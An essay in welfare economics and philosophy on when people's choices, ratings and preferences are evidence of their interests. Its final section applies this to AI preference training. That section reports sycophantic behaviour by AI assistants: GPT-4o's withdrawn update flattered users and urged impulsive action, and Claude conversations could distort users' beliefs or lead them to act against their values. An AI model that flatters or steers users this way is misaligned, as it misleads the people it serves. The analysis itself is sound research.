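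A defender of Hausman might reply that these listeners misremembered how unpleasant the longer sound was, and so were not well informed. But this reply depends on the total amount of unpleasantness being what matters. If how people feel about the experience afterwards matters more, the listeners may have chosen well. The platitude that less pain is better, other things being equal, doesn't settle the question, because the shorter sound leaves a worse memory. We can't tell whether the listeners chose well without taking a position on what is good for people, which Hausman hoped to avoid.

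Hersch concludes that policy-makers must commit to a theory of well-being, choose a measure on practical grounds such as cost, or give up trying to promote well-being. This seems too pessimistic about ordinary decisions. When a person's choice conflicts with other evidence about her welfare, we can often find a fault that counts as one on every theory, such as a false belief about what something costs. We can see that Arthur misread the brochure, for example, without deciding between hedonism and its rivals. Where we find no such fault, as with the unpleasant sounds, Hersch is right that we can't resolve the conflict while staying neutral between theories.

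Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, accepts that findings in behavioural economics undermine the traditional practice of deferring to individuals about what makes them better or worse off. Economists may therefore have to rely more on platitudes about welfare than Hausman first needed them to. The less they can defer to people's choices, the more they have to use their own ideas of what is good for people, and the harder it becomes to limit those ideas to what everyone agrees on.

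### What an outsider can check

Arthur's daughter can learn a lot about his preference without a theory of welfare. She can start by finding out whose good he had in mind. She might ask what he would want if she lived in New Zealand and couldn't visit him in either place. If he would then rather stay in his house, his preference for moving is better evidence of his concern for her than of what is good for him. He may not answer honestly, since people who make sacrifices often hide them.

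She can also ask whether he knows what the monthly fee is, how fast it has risen, and what will happen if he becomes too ill to live in the flat. The village sent him a brochure, but he may not have taken these facts in. A mistake about the colour of the curtains hardly matters, but if learning one of these facts would change his mind, his present preference is weak evidence of his interests.

Experiencing an option is different from knowing facts about it. Arthur has lived in his house for forty years but has seen the flat only on one sunny afternoon, so he is likely to be right about what he would be leaving but could easily be wrong about what he would be getting. Two weeks in the guest flat would help, although a stay in June may not show him what living there in January is like. Experience can also change a person's standards, as it may have for the dialysis patients discussed earlier,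 so the judgments of people who have lived in the village for years aren't perfectly reliable either.

The salesman gains from Arthur's preference if he works on commission, and the daughter might gain too, since she would no longer have to drive over every weekend. A preference can still be good evidence of a person's interests when someone else gains from it, as bakers do when people want bread. It matters more whether the person who encouraged the preference would lose anything if it turned out to be mistaken. A village that refunds everything to residents who leave within six months has a reason to discourage people who wouldn't like it there. If everybody around Arthur wanted him to move and he still preferred to stay, his preference would deserve extra weight, for the same reason that those who resisted the salesman were right 85% of the time.

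Finally, she can wait to see whether the preference lasts. If Arthur first mentioned moving in November, the day after a fall, she might ask him again in the spring. If he soon stopped wanting to move, the preference was probably an effect of the fall. A lasting preference is better evidence of his interests, but it gives her less reason for confidence than a quickly fading one gives her for doubt, because addictions and habits also last, and so do preferences that a salesman renews with a monthly telephone call.

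Arthur could pass all these checks and still be wrong. They test fairly directly whether he is informed and looking after himself, but only indirectly whether he is a good judge of what would suit him. If he has moved twice before and was glad both times, that is some reason to trust his judgment now. But this won't convince someone who doubts that being glad about a decision shows it was a good one, which is a milder form of Hersch's problem.

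### When other people know better

Other people's judgement can be better evidence of a person's interests than her own preference, most clearly when they have facts that she lacks. Ron, who had pneumonia, asked for drug B, but his doctor knew that a different drug would cure him. Ron's preference for recovery was excellent evidence of what was good for him, but his preference for drug B was evidence only of what he believed about drugs. Other people's judgement can also be better evidence when a person is drunk, delirious or has a strong craving, even if she has all the relevant facts.

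Sometimes other people can judge what is in a person's interests while knowing almost nothing about her. *Nudge* (2008), by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, is about influencing people's choices by changing how the options are arranged. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* uses the example of car parks where the exit gate doesn't open until the driver has taken back her credit card. The gate's designer has never met the driver, but can safely assume that she doesn't want to leave her card behind. If she drove off without it, that would be a lapse of attention and no evidence that she was better off without the card.

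Even when someone else's judgement is better evidence, the person's own preference still counts. Suppose Arthur's doctor, who is right about such things 85% of the time, thinks he should stay in his house, while Arthur, whose preferences are right 74% of the time, wants to move. If the odds were even to begin with and their errors are independent, the chance that the doctor is right is

(0.85 × 0.26) / (0.85 × 0.26 + 0.15 × 0.74) ≈ 67%.

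The doctor is still more likely to be right, but Arthur's disagreement has cut the probability from 85% to 67%. If they had agreed, the probability would have risen to about 94%. These figures hold only if Arthur made up his own mind. If he was just repeating what the doctor had told him, their agreement would not have raised the probability.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that outsiders seldom know better than a person what is good for her, at least in matters that mainly concern her. He thought that people care more about their own well-being than almost anyone else does, and that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than others can. Society, he argued, has to rely on general assumptions, which may be false, and which officials may misapply to individuals even when true. Mill wrote that when the public interferes with purely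 personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place."

Mill claimed only that people usually have better motives and better information than those who would overrule them, not that they are always good judges of their own interests. Because this is a comparison, it partly answers Sarch's question about whether preferences are the best evidence available. It also means that Arthur's daughter should examine his advisers the same way she examines him. The doctor may know more about falls than Arthur does, but may never have asked whether he would miss his garden, or may be worried mainly about being blamed if he breaks a hip.

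The argument is strongest when the answer depends on a person's own tastes and circumstances. It is much weaker for technical questions, such as whether the company that runs the village is about to go bankrupt. Caring a great deal about their own welfare doesn't help people answer such questions, except by giving them a reason to ask someone who knows.

Mill recognised exceptions. He thought a bystander may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. In *Principles of Political Economy*, he added that the presumption in favour of a person's own judgement holds only when that judgement is based on actual, and especially present, personal experience. He therefore doubted that people are good judges when they bind themselves irrevocably to something they haven't tried.

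Selling the house would be that kind of decision. Arthur's daughter would probably do better to help him rent the flat for a winter before he sells than to try to work out whether he or the doctor is more likely to be right. If he still wants to move when spring comes, his preference will be much better evidence than it is now.

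## Inferring interests from inconsistent choices

Arthur may be wrong about the flat, but his daughter at least knows that he would rather move. Other people reverse their choice when the same options are described differently, so it is unclear which choice, if either, is evidence of their interests.

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea described a famous example in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001). A large American company offered its employees a 401(k) plan, a retirement account into which workers pay part of their wages. At first, new employees had to sign up to join. Then the company began enrolling them automatically, at 3% of their pay, unless they opted out. Under the new rule, 86% of new employees took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before. These were different people, but it is hard to believe that they cared so differently about their old age. More than a third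 of the workforce seem to have preferred whichever option was the default.

Perhaps these workers mainly preferred to avoid the paperwork. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, discuss a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which changing one's contributions costs a worker the equivalent of $250 in time and trouble. Together with frequent job changes and employer contributions that workers lose if they leave early, this cost is enough to explain why new employees neither rush to join nor bother to opt out. A worker isn't contradicting herself if she doesn't join this month because the small gain isn't worth the trouble to her.

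If this explanation is right, the gap should narrow as people get round to choosing. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that among workers who had to sign up themselves, participation rose from about 25% after one month to 80% after twenty. Choi and colleagues studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Projecting from employees' first year and assuming 85% accept the increases would suggest the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income, but the estimate fell to 0.6% when the researchers accounted for what workers did later.

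Part of the reason is that workers left to themselves raised their contributions faster. Many also rejected the automatic increases. In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43% of workers accepted the first increase. Workers who left a firm withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts. Nine firms is a small sample, but the findings suggest that a worker's choices over several years are much better evidence of how much she wants to save than what she did with the form in her first week.

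*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given a mug and could sell it back for the same sums. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Having just been given a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, so there seems to be a mistake, but it is not obvious whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

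Mistakes are easier to identify when there is an independent standard. Infante and colleagues give the example of households that often fail to find the cheapest of several complicated electricity tariffs. The electricity is the same whoever supplies it, so we can safely assume that the households would rather pay less, but there is no similar standard for how much someone should want a mug.

### Reconstructing the choice without the error

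In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They don't rely on people's actual choices for this judgment, because they think many of those choices are bad. By this they mean that people would not have made them with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. A planner should therefore work out what people would have chosen without these limitations and help them get it. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification", a term they borrow from Hausman.

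To infer people's interests from inconsistent choices, economists need a theory of the errors behind those choices. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose past survey answers about risky treatments conflict. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed fitting a psychological model to the answers to measure how far the patient distorts probabilities and how much more she minds losses than she values equal gains. The doctor would then remove these two effects and choose a treatment based on the preferences that remain.

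If we do the same with the mugs, we might say that sellers weigh losing a mug about 2.3 times (7.12/3.12) as heavily as choosers weigh gaining one. If the extra weight is an error, a mug is really worth $3.12. But someone could equally say that people can't appreciate a mug until they are holding it, and so it is really worth $7.12. Both accounts fit the data, so the result depends on which effect the economist calls an error.

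In another experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy, like a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. But if the snack is going to arrive late in the afternoon, a hungry person may have a better idea of what he will feel like eating than someone who has just had lunch, so it isn't clear that a planner should correct for the hunger.

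### Ranking only what people choose consistently

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to avoid deciding what people would have chosen without their errors. They describe each choice by the options the person had and the "ancillary conditions", which may affect the choice but which the analyst considers irrelevant to welfare. How the options were displayed is one example. Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

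Suppose Joe eats in a cafeteria that displays one dish more prominently than the other, and he chooses as follows.

| What is on offer | What is at the front | What Joe takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit and cake | Fruit | Fruit |
| Fruit and cake | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit and liver | Either | Fruit |
| Cake and liver | Either | Cake |

Joe never takes liver when he could have fruit or cake, so both rank above liver. The method doesn't rank fruit against cake, because his choice between them depends on the display. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, such rankings never contain cycles, such as A ranking above B, B above C and C above A. They also show that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choices.

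The ranking can become more complete if the analyst discards choices people made while confused. Suppose a stack of trays hid the fruit whenever the cake was at the front, so Joe thought there was none left. Without those choices, fruit ranks above cake. Fumagalli reports that Bernheim's later test for a mistake requires that the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with information available to him, and that he would otherwise have chosen differently. If Joe saw the fruit but took the cake because it looked delicious, he wasn't confused, so the choice still counts.

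Bernheim defines welfare directly in terms of choice because he sees serious conceptual difficulties in measuring well-being or inferring people's underlying aims. But someone who holds only the evidential view can also use the method, by giving more weight to choices that stay the same when the options are displayed differently.

The method sets a strict standard for ranking options, so it often gives little guidance. If Joe chooses liver over cake at one lunch in a thousand, out of curiosity, the method no longer ranks liver below cake. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, found that "virtually any default contribution rate may be optimal", depending on which theory of behaviour one accepts and which choices one counts. They found fairly robust arguments for only two defaults, zero and the highest rate that the employer will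 match.

The method can also miss errors that people make consistently. Harsanyi's compulsive hand-washers might wash at every opportunity, so the method would rank washing above not washing unless the analyst had independent grounds for discarding those choices. Inconsistency shows that something other than the options is affecting people's choices, but such factors may also affect choices that are consistent.

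### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues object mainly to the first method. It works only if a person's preferences would stop depending on the display once we removed her errors, and they say Thaler and Sunstein never defend this assumption. They imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a computer's memory, and knows every published fact. They ask whether the position of the cream cake would still affect his chances of taking it.

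When Joe takes the cake because it caught his eye and appealed to him, he need not have made any mistake about cake or in his reasoning. It could appeal to SuperReasoner in the same way, and if SuperReasoner has no firm view about cake and fruit, the choice may not call for self-control. Infante and colleagues conclude that preference purification treats a human being as a rational agent with stable preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that keeps him from acting on them. But economists have not explained how the agent comes to have these preferences.

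Thaler and Sunstein need such preferences to distinguish their approach from ordinary paternalism. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate believes this is good for the child, but doesn't claim that the child has made an error by his own standards, since the child wants a real pleasure that chocolate would provide. If Joe has no settled preference for fruit, a cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at the front is in much the same position. She may be doing Joe good, but she can't claim to be carrying out his judgement.

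One defence of the method draws on Hausman's account of preference, on which to prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher after weighing everything one considers relevant. Almost nobody thinks a cake's position is relevant to whether to eat it, so a preference that changes with the position is mistaken by the person's own standards. We therefore have good reason to think that at least one of Joe's choices was mistaken, but we can't tell from this which one.

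Fumagalli replies that a theory of informed preferences doesn't need an inner agent. It requires a person's preferences to be reasonably well informed and consistent, but sets no conditions on the process that produced them. A teacher can correct contradictions in a pupil's essay without supposing that a perfect essay was hidden in the pupil's head. *The econ within or the econ above* replies similarly, distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together.

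Infante and colleagues could answer that if nobody actually has these preferences, it is unclear why they should matter to anyone's welfare. Fumagalli responds that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to serve people's own goals better. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the option she started with and less money. He also cites experiments in which people were willing to revise such choices once they noticed they were circular, which suggests that people accept consistency as a standard and that economists are not just imposing it.

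He adds that economists can use other evidence to find out what people understood. They can track people's eyes to see whether they looked at an option, or ask factual questions, such as whether their employer matches contributions. Where choices still vary, economists can often give a range. The typical student values the mug at between $3.12 and $7.12, so it would be a good buy for her at $2 and a bad one at $10.

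Fumagalli's conditions don't settle which price is right, though. A student could become consistent by always valuing the mug at $3.12 or always at $7.12, and either would stop her from paying for a series of trades that leaves her where she started. Fumagalli accepts that reconstructing preferences usually involves some assumptions about what welfare is, and thinks the same is true of any judgement about welfare. That seems right, but where those assumptions decide the result, it is misleading to say that people are better off as judged by themselves. Their choices often support only a range of values, such as $3.12 to $7.12.

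### Comparing choices with happiness

One way to narrow the range might be to ask people what would make them happy and whether they would choose it. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked about 2,700 people such questions in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). In one scenario, respondents compared a job that paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours' sleep with one that paid $140,000 and left time for only six. They said which they would choose and which would give them a happier life.

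The option people said they would choose matched the one they expected to make them happier 83% of the time, which suggests that choice and expected happiness are usually interchangeable as evidence. The exceptions were systematic. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, social status and the happiness of one's family helped to explain what people would choose, even after accounting for how happy they expected to be. Hedonists and preference theorists will disagree about whether it is a mistake to choose an option that one expects to bring less happiness.

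The choices were hypothetical, which may have made it easier for people to give matching answers. In a later study, Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 561 American medical students who had just made a choice with real consequences, ranking the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students' rankings and their predictions of well-being implied substantially different trade-offs between a programme's prestige and its other attractions. Predictions of life satisfaction matched the rankings more closely than predictions of happy feelings did.

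Predictions can be wrong, so we can also compare choices with how people feel afterwards. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users shortly before the 2018 midterm elections. The median user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. From the users who would accept about that much or less, the researchers randomly chose a group and paid them to stay off Facebook for those four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, and the group's reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

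A much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with nearly 20,000 Facebook users, found a similar but smaller effect, which suggests that the finding is real but small. Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on a measure of emotional state than people who left for only one week.

People who left Facebook in the first experiment also knew less about the news, and some may value being informed, or keeping up with friends, more than a slight improvement in mood. Leaving may therefore not have been good for everyone who demanded $100 to do it. The participants also knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers.

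Evidence about self-control is more informative, because it compares people's behaviour with their own plans. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them an app that let them limit their own future use. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet their use of social media and similar apps fell by about 16% over twelve weeks. The researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, though this estimate, unlike the 16% fall, depends on their economic model.

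Platforms often choose what to show people by predicting what they will click on, share or reply to. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared this approach with what users say they want. They asked 806 Twitter users about tweets the platform's algorithm had selected for them and about the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's selections expressed anger, compared with 52% of the recent tweets. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets, although they slightly preferred its selection overall. The study covered one platform in early 2023, but it suggests that clicks are a worse guide to which political tweets people want to see than to which other tweets they want to see.

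### Two selves and one record of use

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces the question of why people would spend time on things they don't want with the example of a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest eats nearly all of the crisps, and the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may have loved them, or she may be hoping that he will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

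Their model divides a person into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and measures benefit by what the reflective self wants. Suppose a woman scrolls through posts on her phone. While her reflective self is interested, each post is worth v to her on average and costs W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. After each post, there is a probability q that she is still interested. Once she has lost interest, every further post is worth nothing and still costs W, but with probability p her impulsive self is drawn in and moves on to the next post before she can think about leaving. Her expected use and benefit per visit are then

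Posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the posts she sees while she is interested and the second covers those she sees afterwards. If the benefit would be negative, her reflective self doesn't open the app. The table below uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Posts viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
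| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Hardest she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Beyond that | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

She views ten posts per visit both when the content is as hard to stop viewing as she will tolerate and when it stays interesting for longer. She gets no benefit in the first case and a benefit of 10 in the second, but a platform can't distinguish the two if it records only how long she stays.

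Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the content that maximizes use always leaves the user with no benefit. She keeps visiting as long as she gets any benefit, so the platform can increase her use by making the content a little harder to stop using. If it goes slightly too far, she quits. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. The platform in the model wants to benefit its users, but it assumes that people who stay longer are getting more out of it.

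Content that is hard to stop viewing may also be more enjoyable. If v rises from 2 to 2 + 0.8p in the example, benefit first increases with p, reaching 6 when p is 0.5 and she views six posts. Benefit then falls as use keeps growing, until she views between thirteen and fourteen posts for no benefit. More use therefore indicates more benefit only up to a certain level, which the record of use doesn't show.

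The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is close to what Infante and colleagues object to. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this perspective without arguing that it is always correct. It seems right for someone who sets a limit on her phone and is glad of it. It is less convincing for the man who loves dancing but was taught to be ashamed of it, since his reflective self would consider an evening of dancing wasted.

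The model is also optimistic because the users in it know roughly how much they get out of a visit, so they never keep returning to something that leaves them worse off. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. A user who expects to look at five posts but looks at fifteen may keep opening an app that harms her.

### When each kind of evidence fails

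Sticking with a default is weak evidence of a person's interests when changing it is a nuisance and the benefit seems small or distant. It is better evidence if she has had several years and several reminders to change it. The time she spends on something is weak evidence when stopping takes effort, as with crisps or an endless stream of posts. It then helps to look at decisions she makes away from the temptation, such as whether she reinstalls an app after a month without it.

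Asking people what they want avoids these problems but has its own. Like the healthy people who were asked to imagine dialysis, people who answer a survey about social media may exaggerate how much it matters to their lives, because they are thinking about it at the time. People may also say they want serious news because they would like to be the sort of person who reads it. When Milli and colleagues considered ranking tweets by what users said they wanted, they found less anger and hostility, but also signs that users would see less from the other political side. (The next section looks at what people's ratings of chatbots record.)

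Agreement between different kinds of evidence about a person's interests means little if they aren't independent. When a hungry man chooses a Mars bar and says he wants one, his hunger may explain both. If he also chooses it after lunch, and is still pleased with his choice the following week, there is much less reason to doubt him.

If the person is available, it may be simplest to show her the inconsistency and ask what she thinks of it. Bleichrodt and his co-authors recommend this for patients whose answers conflict, and propose their statistical correction only when that isn't possible. A worker who never joined her company's retirement plan might say that she can't afford to, that she didn't know her employer would match her contributions, or that she has been meaning to join since March. Each answer would give her employer different evidence about whether enrolling her would benefit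 her.

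## What the preference data used to train AI systems record

A company that trains an AI assistant often has only a record of which answers people picked and has to guess at their reasons, whereas an employer can ask a worker why she never joined the retirement plan.

Suppose Rosa, who is furious with her brother, asks an AI assistant whether to send him a letter she has written. In answer A, the assistant tells her that her anger is justified and sharpens the letter. In answer B, it asks what she hopes the letter will achieve and suggests waiting a day. The company that makes the assistant shows both answers to 100 people, and 73 pick A.

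### From picks to scores

The company uses many such comparisons to train a preference model, which gives each answer a score, s. The model treats the chance that someone picks A as the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit people's choices as closely as possible. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the chance of picking A is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%, which fits the 100 people's choices. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%. Once trained, the model can also score answers that nobody has compared.

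The formula is a special case of what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most common model of imperfect choice in AI research. This model makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses options with more expected utility. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the best option. With two options, β set to 1 and scores in place of utilities, it gives the formula above. The model allows only for random mistakes, so it fits the people in Arthur's position who tossed a coin better than those who had listened to the salesman.

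The company then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. To illustrate the effect, suppose the assistant writes several drafts and sends the one with the highest score. If half its drafts resemble A and these all outscore the rest, it sends an answer like A 75% of the time with two drafts and 97% of the time with five. Hardly anyone will then get an answer like B, although more than a quarter of the people preferred it.

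The score also doesn't show how the 73 and the 27 differ. Everybody might find A slightly better and waver a little, or A might be much better for people whose brothers will apologise and much worse for people whose brothers will never speak to them again. The model would give A the same score in either case, and Rosa could be in the minority.

### What a pick leaves open

Rosa's own pick would be good evidence of her interests under much the same conditions as Arthur's wish to move, if she also looks beyond the next few minutes and answer A hasn't swayed her. A paid rater who picks A is judging what is good for a stranger, or just following the company's instructions about what counts as helpful. Tan and colleagues object that developers often treat such judgements, which apply one particular standard, as people's preferences all things considered.

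Even a correct pick shows little about how good an answer is. Adding 10 to both answers' scores would leave every prediction unchanged, so A could be the better of two bad answers, just as the servant's job was better than begging.

Collecting more picks will not necessarily reveal what people were aiming at. The table gives three explanations of the same 73%, with invented numbers.

| What the raters are like | Which answer serves their aims better | How they choose | Chance of picking A |
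|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | A, by 1 | By what serves their aims | 73% |
| Easily flattered | B, by 0.5 | They add 1.5 to an answer that agrees with the user | 73% |
| Perverse | B, by 1 | They favour whatever serves their aims worse (β = −1) | 73% |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide a person into her aims and a "planner", which is whatever turns her aims into behaviour, including all her biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of aims, because we can always imagine a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the aims are. Watching the person for longer does not help, since the result holds even if we know what she would do in every situation.

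Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not help here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and merely behaves as she does. Another is that she wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing, and so never makes a mistake. A sensible account of a human being, with real aims and a long list of biases, is more complicated than either of these. It is also about as complicated as its mirror image, in which she has the opposite aims and always pursues them as badly as possible. (The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has an agreed definition of one, so they call these results semi-formal.)

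We reject the explanation that raters are perverse because of what we already think people are like. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we have to bring such assumptions to the data. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that we share many of these assumptions.

Choosing between the sound raters and the flattered ones is harder. A company could try to measure how much raters favor answers that agree with them by comparing answers that give the same advice in different tones. It would then have to decide whether this preference is an error, as economists had to decide whether $3.12 or $7.12 was the right price for a mug. A hedonist might want to keep some of it, since people enjoy having someone take their side.

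### Training on more than ratings

In practice, developers add their own assumptions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the training of assistants had moved well beyond human feedback alone. It often included artificial examples that developers generated from a written specification, or "constitution", describing how the assistant should behave. Human feedback still played a central part. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company rewards, including whether answers are correct, safe, in line with its published specification and liked by users, and someone has to decide how much each should count.

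By its own account, OpenAI made a mistake in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. One of several changes in the update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse.

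OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. If those ratings favour flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

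The time horizon was the condition that failed most clearly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal, says it focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. For example, a user who enjoys hearing that his business plan is brilliant can give the response a thumbs-up before the plan loses him money.

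A defender of user choice can point out that user feedback after the release helped lead OpenAI to withdraw the update. On this view, the company should keep relying on what users want but find a better way to learn it. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose among several personalities, since no single default could suit 500 million people a week. This answer is reasonable if users can tell when an assistant is flattering them, and some evidently can. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. One user tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately weak ideas for his start-up, and it praised them all. Others put the same question to several chatbots, or wrote instructions to make ChatGPT more critical. But people who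 complain about flattery on a forum have already noticed it, so we cannot learn from their posts how many others have not.

### Ratings before and after regret

A much larger study with evidence on thumbs ratings comes from Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and at academic institutions. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, to find those that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act against her values. In one common pattern, people asked Claude what to say to someone they were dating and apparently sent its words unchanged.

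Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

To see whether users liked such conversations, the researchers classified a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did those with such potential to distort value judgements or actions.

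The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the potential had been realised. Ratings were above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values or made value judgements that were not their own. The latter group often expressed regret, and some who had sent messages that Claude wrote came back and said things like "it wasn't me".

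In the cases of false beliefs, the information condition failed. Someone who thinks that Claude has helped her uncover a plot against her will rate it highly, and her rating cannot reveal a mistake that she has not noticed. Claude also partly shapes her judgement, though the researchers found that it more often endorsed what users already believed than invented falsehoods. In the cases of regretted messages, the problem was again the time horizon. A man may be delighted with a message when he first reads it, but appalled by the reply he gets after sending it.

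The contrast between the ratings is suggestive, but it is partly a result of the method. The classifier identified regretted actions largely from expressions of regret, and people who regretted taking Claude's advice were unlikely to rate it highly. The study also could not follow users from one conversation to the next, and it did not track the same users from approval to regret. The researchers add that each rating covers a whole conversation, that nobody knows how the users would have rated a different answer, and that the classifiers make mistakes. They examined only one company's assistant, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

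A defender of user choice can reply that a *potential* for distortion is not a harm, and that many people sensibly ask a friend to help them write a difficult message. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer to others. They also measured whether people's beliefs were accurate and their actions true to their values, which is not the same as measuring welfare. The low ratings from people with regrets suggest that users do give lower ratings once they know about a bad outcome, but the defense is weaker for users who never find out.

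Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, since developers do not usually train an assistant directly on raw thumbs ratings. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had an AI model write 3,600 conversations in which a user, for example, asks Claude to confirm a doubtful claim or tell her what to do. They selected the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering answer, meaning one that settles the matter for the user when it could have helped her think it through. They then generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to choose among them, much as in the example of Rosa's drafts.

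The rate of disempowering answers stayed roughly the same however many drafts the preference model chose from. It would have risen sharply if the model had consistently scored such answers above others, and fallen almost to zero if it had consistently scored them below. This is a better result than the thumbs ratings would suggest, perhaps because Anthropic had also trained the model to reward honesty and harmlessness, but the model still did not protect users from such answers. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result does not show how often such answers occur in ordinary use. The AI grader was also inconsistent, and sometimes classified the same advice differently just because one version added something like "but you know best".

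### Choosing the assistant that agrees

The thumbs ratings don't show what people would choose if they could compare a flattering assistant with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 Americans discuss a personal problem with three assistants. One was designed to agree with and support the user's views, one to stay neutral, and one to challenge those views. The assistants were unlabelled and presented in random order. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the third expected by chance.

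These people were more likely than the others to say that their assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

The people who chose the flattering assistant had tried the alternatives, were choosing for themselves, and wanted to feel understood, so it would be wrong to say they had been fooled. But their choice differed from what people say they want from AI. In another study by the same researchers, 228 people rated how much different kinds of support would matter to them. They wanted understanding and recognition much more from people close to them than from AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both.

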